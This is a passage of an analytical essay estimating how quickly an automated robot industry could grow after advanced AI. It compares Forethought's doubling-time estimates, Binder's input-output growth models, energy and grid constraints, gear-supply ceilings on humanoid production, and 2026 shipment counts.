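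Finally, they subtract the cost of human thinking from the robot's price, since AI would do the design and management. If human thinking accounts for half the price, the doubling time halves to about a year or less. They give this method less weight than the first.

That is sensible, because the $100,000 is the price of humanoids on sale in 2025, while the $240,000 is what a hypothetical robot would produce if it matched a skilled worker at everything. A robot with hands as good as a skilled worker's might cost several times as much at first. At $400,000, the simple payback time rises from five months to twenty, before any correction for factories.

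How fast robots could multiply also depends on how long they last. A robot that takes a year to pay for itself and wears out after a year can only replace itself, so the population never grows. Working around the clock triples a robot's earnings in the calculation, but it would also wear out the joints sooner. Timothy B. Lee raised this worry in the debate with Cotra, and Davidson and Hadshar include no figure for a robot's lifespan.

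The wage is also a problem, because a worker earns $40,000 using trucks, tools and machines that somebody else paid for. The first extra robots could use spare equipment or work the night shift, but later ones would need their own equipment. If they had to share, each would add less than $240,000.

### One year or a few

Davidson and Hadshar describe the initial doubling time in two ways. The main text gives it as "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade", while the appendix with the calculations concludes "a few years, rather than months or decades". They use one year to calculate later growth, and other forecasters have used that figure too. Over five years, doubling annually multiplies the number of robots by 32, while doubling every two and a half years multiplies it by 4.

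They give some reasons to expect the faster end of the range. People would help the robots at first, and existing factories could switch to making them. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. That is twice as long as the headline estimate, although the companies making them did not have abundant AI labour. But those companies could also get supplies from the rest of the economy, which an industry doubling everything at once could not do.

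Fewer than 100,000 humanoids had ever been made when Davidson and Hadshar wrote the note. At one doubling a year, that stock would take more than three years to reach a million and ten to reach 100 million. But Davidson and Hadshar do not predict such a slow start, because self-reproduction limits growth only once there are more robots than existing factories could make. Until then, a country can expand robot production by taking steel, machine tools and workers from other industries.

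For a force of a few million robots, the speed of conversion may therefore matter more than the doubling time. The doubling time becomes important when robots number in the hundreds of millions, or when a government wants enough factories and power stations to outproduce the rest of the world.

### How growth speeds up

If robot technology didn't improve, the doubling time would stay the same. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shorten, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Economists call this relationship between a product's cost and the total made so far an experience curve. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

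Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable curve for how the cost of robots falls as production grows, so they looked at other industries. Production of electronic and other hardware has to double between 1 and 2.5 times to halve the cost. The range is 1 to 10 doublings for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy, and the figure for the economy as a whole is about 3. Computer chips need only 0.2, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as an outlier. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates 1 doubling for robots but does not publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

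That range covers very different futures. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves in steps until it reaches about three weeks.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Growth in the stock of robots | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-fold | 1.9 years |
| 3 | about 4,100-fold | 5.6 years |
| 5 | about 1 million-fold | 9.4 years |

If the first speed-up takes three doublings, which is the figure for the whole economy, it comes only after three years. It would therefore have little effect on a war fought in the second year.

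The evidence also applies only loosely to robots. The figures for chips, farming and the economy as a whole relate progress to research spending rather than to units produced, so the paper has to assume that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. The paper also warns that some other kind of equipment, such as machine tools or power lines, could hold back everything else if it gets cheaper more slowly than robots do.

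A commenter on Forethought's note, who found the analysis close to *AI 2027* but perhaps two to four times slower, argued that a superintelligence would have a steeper experience curve because it needs fewer experiments to learn the same thing. A co-author replied that learning more from each robot would produce a single jump. An AI that learned ten times as much per robot would reach any given doubling time with a tenth as many robots, such as 10 billion instead of 100 billion, and then continue along the same curve. The commenter answered that engineers with good theory can get a bridge right on the first attempt, where earlier builders needed a thousand failures. The co-author accepted that a superintelligence might find methods that improve its learning this much, and that if the gains came gradually they would look like a steeper curve.

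### What living things suggest about the maximum

Davidson and Hadshar compare robots with animals that have brains, because bacteria, some of which double within hours, are too simple to rebuild an economy. A fruit fly matures in about a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions a pair could become 202 adults in eight days. Rats double in about six weeks. They concluded that doubling times of days or weeks were a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could reproduce.

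They also checked whether robots would fill the planet before reaching such speeds. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered humanoids that used 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times the number made so far. If the doubling time starts at one year, extending the experience curves over that much growth shortens it to a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive case. No factory could assemble anything that fast, so the curves must stop applying long before that point, and the agreement between the cautious case and the flies is weak evidence.

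A commenter objected that biology sets a lower bound on the possible speed, because a superintelligence could presumably design something better than evolution has. One of the authors agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. Forethought now says the estimate could be wrong in either direction, because engineers might beat evolution, but flies might also be unable to rebuild an economy. Physics gives some support to the first possibility. *How quickly can a bacterium grow?* (Trafton, 2013) reports that, according to a model of replication by the MIT physicist Jeremy England, *E. coli* could grow much faster without violating the second law of thermodynamics.

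A better reason to doubt that machines could reproduce as fast as flies came from a commenter, who pointed out that animals get ready-made molecules from their food, while industry has to extract metal from rock, using perhaps a hundred times the energy per kilogram. An author countered with duckweed, a small floating plant that makes its own food from sunlight and doubles in days. The commenter replied that duckweed gets its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, so it doesn't have to break up rock. The biological comparison therefore works best for machines made mostly of carbon, and is much weaker for missiles and steel robots.

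Another commenter proposed avoiding the problem by growing robots from living tissue. A thousand modified flies that doubled every two days would reach the mass of 10 billion large robots in about 100 days, and could then merge into bigger bodies. The author doubted that metamorphosis could do this, noted that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, and asked how such creatures would take instructions. Other readers thought designing them would require a superintelligent understanding of biology.

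### How much output goes into growth

In the same exchange, the author volunteered an assumption that, if wrong, could slow growth far more than most of the corrections in the note. The calculations assume that every machine is used to make more machines. At present, people consume about 80% of output and reinvest about 20%. If that continued, Forethought's doubling times would be five times longer, so a doubling time of one year would become five years.

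Reinvestment is partly a political choice. A government that expects a war can hold down consumption, but a democracy whose voters have just lost their jobs to AI might find that difficult. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in the industrial explosion, and whether such a government could lose the race to powerful AI but still win the industrial race.

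A listener questioned whether an AI could plan such an economy without market prices. An AI might work out what a chair costs to make, but it would be harder to work out how much a particular person wants one, or how much they would have to be paid to dig a trench. This is mainly a problem for an economy that serves consumers. If most output is more factories, the planner has far fewer preferences to discover.

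Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. If one country reinvested everything and doubled its economy every year while its rival took five years to double, it would double in size relative to its rival in 15 months. But if it grew only by building more of the same factories, it would still have to design the better weapons that a 30-year lead implies and get them to work.

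## Economic models of a self-reproducing industry

Work on flows between industries by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, supports Forethought's estimate of roughly annual doubling. Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), sets out the calculation for an American economy that is fully automated but keeps today's production methods. It also finds that this economy could not grow that fast at first, because it makes too few machines and too little metal.

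### What an input-output table records

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other. The column for cars, for example, gives the steel, glass, electricity and other goods that go into a dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) recounts that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for another war.

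These tables cover the materials that industries use up. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. With both, one can calculate how quickly the whole system could copy itself.

Suppose a country has only steelworks and machine shops, which use the same kind of machine. Building a machine takes ten tons of steel. A machine in a steelworks makes 20 tons of steel a year, and a machine in a shop builds one new machine a year. To build one machine a year, the country therefore needs one machine in a shop and half a machine in a steelworks. Every 1.5 machines add one more each year, so the economy can grow by 1/1.5, or 0.67, a year. New machines go into use at once, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69/0.67, or just over a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the growth rate falls to 0.57 and the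 doubling time rises to 1.2 years.

This is the country's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. The country can sustain this rate only if it has two machines in the shops for every one in the steelworks. If the steelworks have more machines than that, steel piles up, and if they have fewer, the shops run out of steel.

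For the United States, Binder does the same calculation with 398 industries. The condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

*x* lists the output of each industry, and *g* is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, *A* gives the materials it uses, *D* the worn-out equipment it must replace, and *B* the equipment it needs. All output goes into materials, replacements or new capacity, and people consume nothing. Binder solves for the mix of industries that lets them all keep growing at the same rate, and for that rate.

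### Doubling once a year

Binder's model keeps today's production methods but replaces every worker with machines. In the model, a robot body costs $30,000 and, working around the clock, does the work of about four full-time employees. An AI server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 rests on Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain, and the top of his plausible range is 10,000 times the bottom.

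If firms use their equipment as much as they do now, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.56 a year, doubling in 15 months. If plants run day and night, stopping only for things like maintenance and tool changes, the rate is 0.79 and the doubling time is under 11 months.

Binder's article goes too far in adding that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not change the growth rate significantly. In the series, such a rise cuts the rate by about 40%, to 0.33 with present use of equipment and 0.46 with plants running day and night. Costs that high are not far-fetched, since Binder puts the price of today's humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. But those prices are for small batches with a lot of custom engineering, and mass production should lower them.

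The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as Binder adds each complication to the ones above it.

| | Equipment used as now | Plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction lags | 18 months | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 months | 26 months |

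Declining ore quality has little effect on growth. Copper ore mined in 1900 was about 2% metal, and today's is about 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy five times the present size would be mining ore with 0.25% copper and would need twice as much mining equipment per ton. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer ores reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02. At ten times the present size, copper ore approaches the grade below which the metal is bound up in ordinary rock and is far harder to extract. By then, aluminium could replace copper in most wiring.

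Oil is more of a problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the reserves. Binder's growth rate with plants running day and night falls from 0.79 to 0.50 if nuclear power replaces fossil fuels, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. At those rates the economy doubles in 17 or 18 months, before counting construction lags. The table above includes only a doubling of the equipment needed for extraction, so it understates how much a full switch would slow growth. Four hours of storage would also be too little to power a grid through a winter night. However, a government in a hurry to arm itself could burn coal and gas for the first few doublings, despite the harm to the climate.

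Construction lags reduce the growth rate more when growth is fast, because the materials in a half-built factory could have gone into something already producing. An average lag of two years for buildings would cut the rate from 0.79 to 0.49. Binder's table assumes six months for buildings and one month for equipment. These are averages over all the materials, and since builders commit materials gradually, a six-month lag corresponds to about a year of construction.

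Results are similar for other rich countries. If labour were free and equipment were used as it is now, rates would range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, where the data are unreliable. The comparison covers only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so it omits China. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder suggests that developing countries might have higher rates because they use more labour and less machinery, but could not find tables detailed enough to check.

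The third part also estimates how much faster growth could be if firms changed their methods, which they chose when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. With nearly free labour, they could do without offices, build machines that cost less and wear out sooner, and bring average plants closer to the best ones. They could also return to older techniques. A steel mill of 1947, for example, needed more workers but less machinery per ton of steel than a modern one. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

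Binder is most confident about the gain from removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices and payroll departments. With the shortest lags in the model, that change alone would allow doubling in nine or ten months. The gain from the older techniques is less certain, because somebody would first have to design and build mills of a kind nobody has ordered for decades.

### An economy with the wrong factories

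These rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy is far from that mix, so none of the rates applies on the day automation arrives.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |

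The invented country shows why this delays growth. Suppose it starts with 27 machines in steelworks and only 3 in machine shops, because it turns most of its steel into cutlery. Ignoring wear, it can build three machines in the first year if it adds none of them to the shops, which is growth of 10%. If it puts every new machine into the shops, the number of machines there doubles in about eight months, but the shops are such a small part of the economy that the total takes 2.4 years to go from 30 machines to 60. After nearly three years the shops have 54 machines and the steelworks 27, which is the right mix. The second doubling, from 60 machines to 120, takes only 13 months.

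In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first estimates the delay for a real economy with a very simple model. Investors divert a fraction *f* of the existing economy's annual output *Y* into an automated sector with capital *K*. That sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at the Von Neumann rate *g*, so its capital increases each year by

*K*′ = *gK* + *fY*

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is

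*K* = (*fY*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of annual output takes *k* dollars of capital, this happens when *K* = *kY*. Putting *kY* in place of *K* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)/*g*

About 13% of American GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as roughly the most that investors could divert. With *g* = 0.6, *k* = 3 and *f* = 0.13, the formula ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)/*g* gives 4.5 years, which Binder rounds to about five. If investors divert only 0.1% of GDP, the formula gives 12.5 years, and Binder gives about twelve.

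In this model, the amount invested affects the timeline less than the growth rate does. Halving the share of GDP that investors divert, from 13% to 6.5%, adds only about a year to the 4.5 years, while halving the growth rate adds nearly two and a half years.

A weapons buildout doesn't require doubling the whole economy. With the same numbers, the automated sector reaches a tenth of the old economy's output in about a year and a half. American military spending is around 3% of GDP, so the sector could already produce a great many weapons by then. But the model has no construction lag, and it lets the automated sector grow using any investment goods, even though many of the goods in that 13% are houses, which can't be used to make lathes.

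### Why energy takes years to double

Binder's fuller model follows 71 industries, each limited by the capacity it has already built and by what the others can supply. An imaginary planner continually decides where to add capacity, while keeping everyone's consumption at today's level. By the turnpike theorem, the planner's best route over a long enough period is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end, almost regardless of what that product is.

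A government arming for a war eight years away would therefore do best to spend the early years making machine tools. One that expects an attack in the second year has to start building missiles sooner, even though each one uses steel and machinery that could have gone into more factories.

In the model, machinery and metals double within months because current production is small compared with what fast growth needs. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity and gas, grow the slowest of the four industries Binder plots. They are already a large part of the economy, so there are fewer spare resources to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything needs energy.

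Without construction lags, if firms use equipment as they do now, energy output doubles in 4.3 years, quadruples in 6.2 and reaches eight times today's level in 7.7. If everything runs day and night, these times fall to 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years. Part of the speedup probably comes from using existing power stations more, because American utilities run at 73% of capacity in Binder's data.

Lags and consumption slow this down. The table gives the years until energy output first doubles, with everything running day and night.

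| Limit on the share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. With a half-year lag and half of output invested, the next doubling takes only 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70% of output does not help, because the industries that make machines and buildings cannot expand faster.

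The model measures the delay from the point of full automation. Binder says the real delay could be longer, because investors might hesitate and the first automated building crews would still be learning. It could also be shorter, because much of the economy would probably have shifted towards machinery before automation was complete. Binder expects a boom in which investors outbid everyone else for machine tools and builders, the prices of physical goods rise, and idle factories reopen. Factory employment might rise for a while.

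Binder's remark that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production is true only after growth has settled at one doubling a year. Energy output does not double even once in the first two years after full automation, so a country that automated two years before its rival would at first have a much smaller lead.

*AI 2027* gets its early speed from converting car plants. Binder's model also considers reusing existing capital. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, and the planner in the model can tear some of it down for parts. This brings the doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. Most of the capital makes things people need, and much of the rest is housing. But energy output is the wrong measure for a car plant that switches to making robots. Conversion could still produce an early burst of robots or drones, while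 doing almost nothing to speed up the growth that follows.

In Binder's model, if everything runs day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. If the stock is doubling annually when it passes 20 million, factories are making about 14 million robots a year, or a little over a million a month. *AI 2027* has factories reach that rate one year after superintelligence. Binder's model takes about four years to reach it, counting from full automation, which comes later than superintelligence. Binder finds the model's early figures broadly comparable with Epoch AI's ceilings for humanoid production.

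The planner needs those 20 million robots for growth. At $30,000 each, they would cost $600 billion, spread over several years. Binder notes that making robots is not a significant constraint compared with producing energy and raw materials. A government that wanted soldiers more than factories could build a larger force sooner, if it could get enough motors, gears and chips.

### Chips, customers and odds

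A reader of the first part objected that chips might be a bottleneck, because chipmaking is so complex and has such long lead times that extra money might not double production every year. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a country can compensate for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. But he said the question needed more work, because a chip shortage could be hidden inside a larger sector.

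That concession is important because a cheap part can still be hard to replace, and a robot is useless without a chip to control it. The answer also depends heavily on Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. At its central value, 20 million robots need about 600,000 servers, or five million AI chips. If matching a brain took a hundred times as much computing, they would need 500 million chips. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a great deal, but expects costs to keep falling.

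Another common objection is that nobody would buy so much, since people can use only so many cars. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months, and its supply of consumer goods would double at the same rate.

Consumer demand of that size would support only three or four doublings, but that is enough for a very large robot force. In a military buildup, competing governments could also keep buying after households had enough, and Binder expects rivalry to push up investment.

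The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti forecast much slower growth, using a model in which machines take over tasks gradually. Growth accelerates, but "remarkably" slowly, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could move to the tasks that still need people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

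This answer works best when many people can learn the remaining tasks. It works less well if only a few thousand people know how to do a task, such as certifying missile guidance systems. But the main disagreement is about whether full automation happens. Binder grants that economists who expect slow growth may be right, but regards their view as a prediction about technology. If machines can do everything, the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model disappear.

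The person who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on a forum criticized the analyses more broadly for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder's model assumes a planner who makes no mistakes and faces no election losses or permit delays. The 2.4 years is therefore close to the fastest possible transition with today's methods. A forecast would have to add time for mistakes and delays, though better technology could offset some of it.

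Binder argues that restraint would be hard to sustain. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and if the United States gave them up, China could end up with a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries stopped, they would have to keep every other country from starting. This makes a permanent halt look unlikely, but it is a weaker argument against delay, because a country that wants to build quickly can still take three years to approve a power line.

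### Waiting for the grid

Present-day evidence also suggests that the longest waits are for energy. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (cited in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Ninety-three large AI sites will need around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*), about as much as Britain uses at its peak. Morales calls power grids, not AI chips, the real bottleneck.

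O'Sullivan (2026), citing the same outlook, reports in *Data centers and AI* that a data centre takes two or three years to build and a high-voltage line or substation roughly twice as long. Grid construction therefore takes about four to six years, or an effective lag of two to three years if builders commit materials gradually. Binder estimates an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years in a robot economy.

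In Binder's model, each extra year of lag delays the first doubling of energy output by about three years. If that trend held up to a two-year lag, the doubling would come about nine years after full automation. That is too pessimistic for the economy as a whole, since machine tools would take less time to install than power lines. But it shows how much the speed of growth depends on whether robots could build a grid several times faster than people do now.

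Part of the wait is institutional. Binder's estimates of construction lags in the third part leave out all regulatory and administrative time. They also exclude backlogs for turbines and transformers, on the grounds that a backlog measures the length of a queue, not construction time. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* gives this some support. More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large users are stuck in connection queues worldwide. The agency estimates that grids could take on up to 1,600 gigawatts of this in the near term with better technology and more flexible rules, while grid expansion continues.

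Leaving out the backlogs is harder to justify for the first few years, because transformer factories have to expand before the queue for transformers shrinks. Binder's 71-industry model cannot show this shortage. At that level of detail, American statistics group transformers with household appliances, so spare capacity for making washing machines would count as spare capacity for making transformers.

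Ordinary growth is also far slower than Binder's model requires. Doubling American energy output in four or five years would mean growing 15–19% a year. Another IEA report, as summarized by REGlobal, forecasts that world electricity demand will grow 3.6% a year to 2030, a rate that would double it in about 20 years. Even that growth requires annual grid spending to rise by about half from roughly $400 billion, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. These forecasts assume human builders and ordinary demand, so they do not show what automated crews could do in an emergency. But the crews would start with a supply industry sized for much slower growth.

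A first robot force would strain the grid much less than an industrial explosion would. In Binder's model a robot uses about one kilowatt, so 20 million working at once would draw 20 gigawatts. The servers controlling them would draw about 7 more at Carlsmith's central estimate. The total is roughly half of what the 93 AI sites will need. A country that had already built those sites could power the robots by switching off some of its other computing, but it would still need energy for the factories and steelworks used to make them.

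## Counting factories and parts

Growth models treat industry as a stock of capital, so they can easily miss a shortage of one kind of gear. The main estimate that starts from today's robots, factories and parts comes from an April 2026 study by Denain and Rivière, who ask how far a sudden, large rise in demand could raise output.

### What the world makes now

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
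|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If these trends continued, factories would be making about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière have little confidence in this number. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Today's humanoids can also do little useful work, so most buyers want them for research or publicity, and that demand may not last. But manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines, so production could grow fast if humanoids become useful.

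The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because customers already use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600, less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

### Factories, floor space and workers

Denain and Rivière allow six to nine months to build a factory in China, which is close to the record. Ten to twelve months is more usual. Their best example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, so converting a car plant is quicker. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol cars to electric ones.

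Denain and Rivière estimate the floor space from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American company Agility Robotics makes humanoid robots. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume it could realistically make about 6,000 a year, or 0.09 per square foot. This is plausible because car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, although RoboFab currently makes less than a tenth of the assumed number.

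At that density, ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building each one would take about 2,000 people, or 40,000 in total. Denain and Rivière estimate, based on battery and car plants, that running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people.

The estimate of 120,000 factory workers looks too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, or one for every 12 robots if it makes 6,000 a year. At that rate, making ten million robots a year would take more than 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's plan implies a higher figure but expect larger factories to be more efficient. Those factories would have to be about seven times as efficient to need only 120,000 people. Still, a determined government could probably find 800,000 workers, who would be about 6% of the thirteen million people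 who work in American manufacturing, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026).

Tesla's plans imply much higher output per square foot. *Tesla Sets Late-Summer Start for Optimus Production at Fremont* (Particle.news) reports that the company is adding more than 5.2 million square feet in Texas, with a long-term goal of ten million humanoids a year. That is nearly two robots per square foot, about 20 times Denain and Rivière's figure. At their rate, the new space would produce fewer than 500,000 robots a year. Tesla may intend to add more buildings later. Otherwise, it would need a far more compact production line than any car maker has.

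### Why gears set the limit

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of precision gears between the motor and the joint that reduces speed and increases force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid needs one at each major joint, usually 20 to 40 in all.

Denain and Rivière divide the world's annual output of each part by the number that one robot needs. The result is the most robots the world could make in a year if every one of those parts went into robots. For humanoids, they get these ceilings for the three main kinds of reducer:

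| Reducer | Typical use | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Current supply therefore caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times the 2025 total. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would each run short above 1.25 million humanoids, and servo motors above about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are no obstacle, because other industries already use them in very large quantities.

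The ceiling depends heavily on the design. The robot in the table has 22 reducers and fairly simple hands. In *BotQ*, the American robot maker Figure expects its suppliers to support 100,000 robots or three million actuators (the motorised units that move the joints) over four years, which is 30 actuators per robot. If each actuator has a reducer and the mix of types stays the same, the ceiling falls to about 370,000.

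Dexterous hands could much further lower the number of robots that present reducer output can supply. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands like these could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more. If all the extra gears were strain wave reducers, a robot would need 56 of them, and present output would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. Existing suppliers also might not be able to make gears small enough for fingers. But many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't require such hands, and better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

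These numbers are rough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because there is no standard parts list and companies rarely publish supply data. Any gaps in the data would mean the true ceilings are higher than Denain and Rivière's figures. But other industries also need reducers and would not give them all up.

A worldwide ceiling is also a poor guide to what one country could build. Stanford University notes that China makes most key robot parts at scale and dominates the mining and processing of the rare earths used in motor magnets. Moving an established supply chain is expensive and disruptive. If the United States were racing China to build robots, it could lose access to many of these parts.

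Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because their tolerances are in micrometres, not nanometres, and they don't need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are already expanding quickly, helped by nearby suppliers and customers. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged suddenly, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million.

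### Three years after a demand shock

For their combined estimate, Denain and Rivière assume that the leap in robots' abilities and the resulting demand shock come at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Building new factories takes much of 2028, which leaves about two years of rapid growth. The table gives annual production rates at the end of 2030.

| | Achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
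|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

They think the lowest range for humanoids is clearly achievable. Reaching it would take no more reducers than suppliers already plan to make by 2030, so most of the uncertainty is about factories. Making more than 15 million would require unusual luck with reducers, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands. The combined estimate is somewhat lower than the 10 to 30 million a year they get by extrapolating from past demand shocks.

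The upper figures for humanoids and four-legged robots probably can't both be reached, because both kinds need planetary reducers. The ceilings imply that a four-legged robot uses four of them. Ten million humanoids and 15 million four-legged robots would then need 120 million reducers a year, 40 times present output and well beyond the 30-fold growth that Denain and Rivière consider possible. The lower ends of the plausible ranges, five million humanoids and eight million four-legged robots, would need about 21 times present output.

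Drone production can grow sooner because it can start in workshops, as it did in Ukraine. At very high volumes, the main shortage is propellers, and possibly chips, but propellers are much easier to make than reducers. If the world made 100 million drones a year, a country that got a tenth of them would have ten million within a year. On these numbers, a very large drone force could arrive well before an equally large force of walking robots.

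### The missing speed-ups

The study leaves out superhuman management and robots that build other robots, both of which matter a great deal in most forecasts of a buildout. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up construction and parts production, but only once many capable robots are at work.

Leaving out robots that build factories is a reasonable simplification for about the first two years, because the first large batches of humanoids would leave the new factories in 2029 and many would go to other customers. Superhuman management could help from the start. If it cut the wait for new factories from a year to six months, an industry that doubled every six months would be making twice as many robots at the end of 2030 as it otherwise would, provided it could get the parts. An AI might also redesign the robot to use fewer reducers. But someone would still have to make the grinding machines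 for a 30-fold increase in gears, and the ceilings don't account for those machines.

The ranges are therefore probably too low for a world with superintelligence, but they are still a useful check on *AI 2027*, in which production reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That rate, 12 million a year, is above the plausible range for humanoids and comes two years earlier. The figures are not directly comparable, because the scenario also counts vehicles and assembly-line machines. But if many of its robots were humanoids, a superintelligence would still have to overcome the shortage of reducers very quickly.

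### Production in 2026

So far the humanoid trend has held up better than the study's warnings might suggest. If production doubled smoothly every six months from 16,000 humanoids in 2025, it would reach 64,000 in 2026. The table compares that path with estimates from the market research firm Counterpoint, which also put the 2025 total at 16,000.

| Period in 2026 | Doubling every six months | Counterpoint's estimate |
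|---|---|---|
| First half | 21,000 | Over 22,000 |
| Third quarter | 18,000 | Over 16,000 |
| First nine months | 39,000 | Over 38,000 |
| Full year | 64,000 | Over 50,000 (August forecast) |

The half-year figure and the forecast come from Counterpoint Research (2026), and the later figures come from a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). The third quarter was slightly below the trend. If the fourth quarter is no better than the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which would mean a doubling time of just under seven months.

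Other counts differ widely. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids for the first half of 2026, up 432% on a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). TechNode (2026) gives 19,100, up from 5,100. A Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The counts differ much less on growth, with IDC's figures implying a doubling time of five months and TechNode's just over six.

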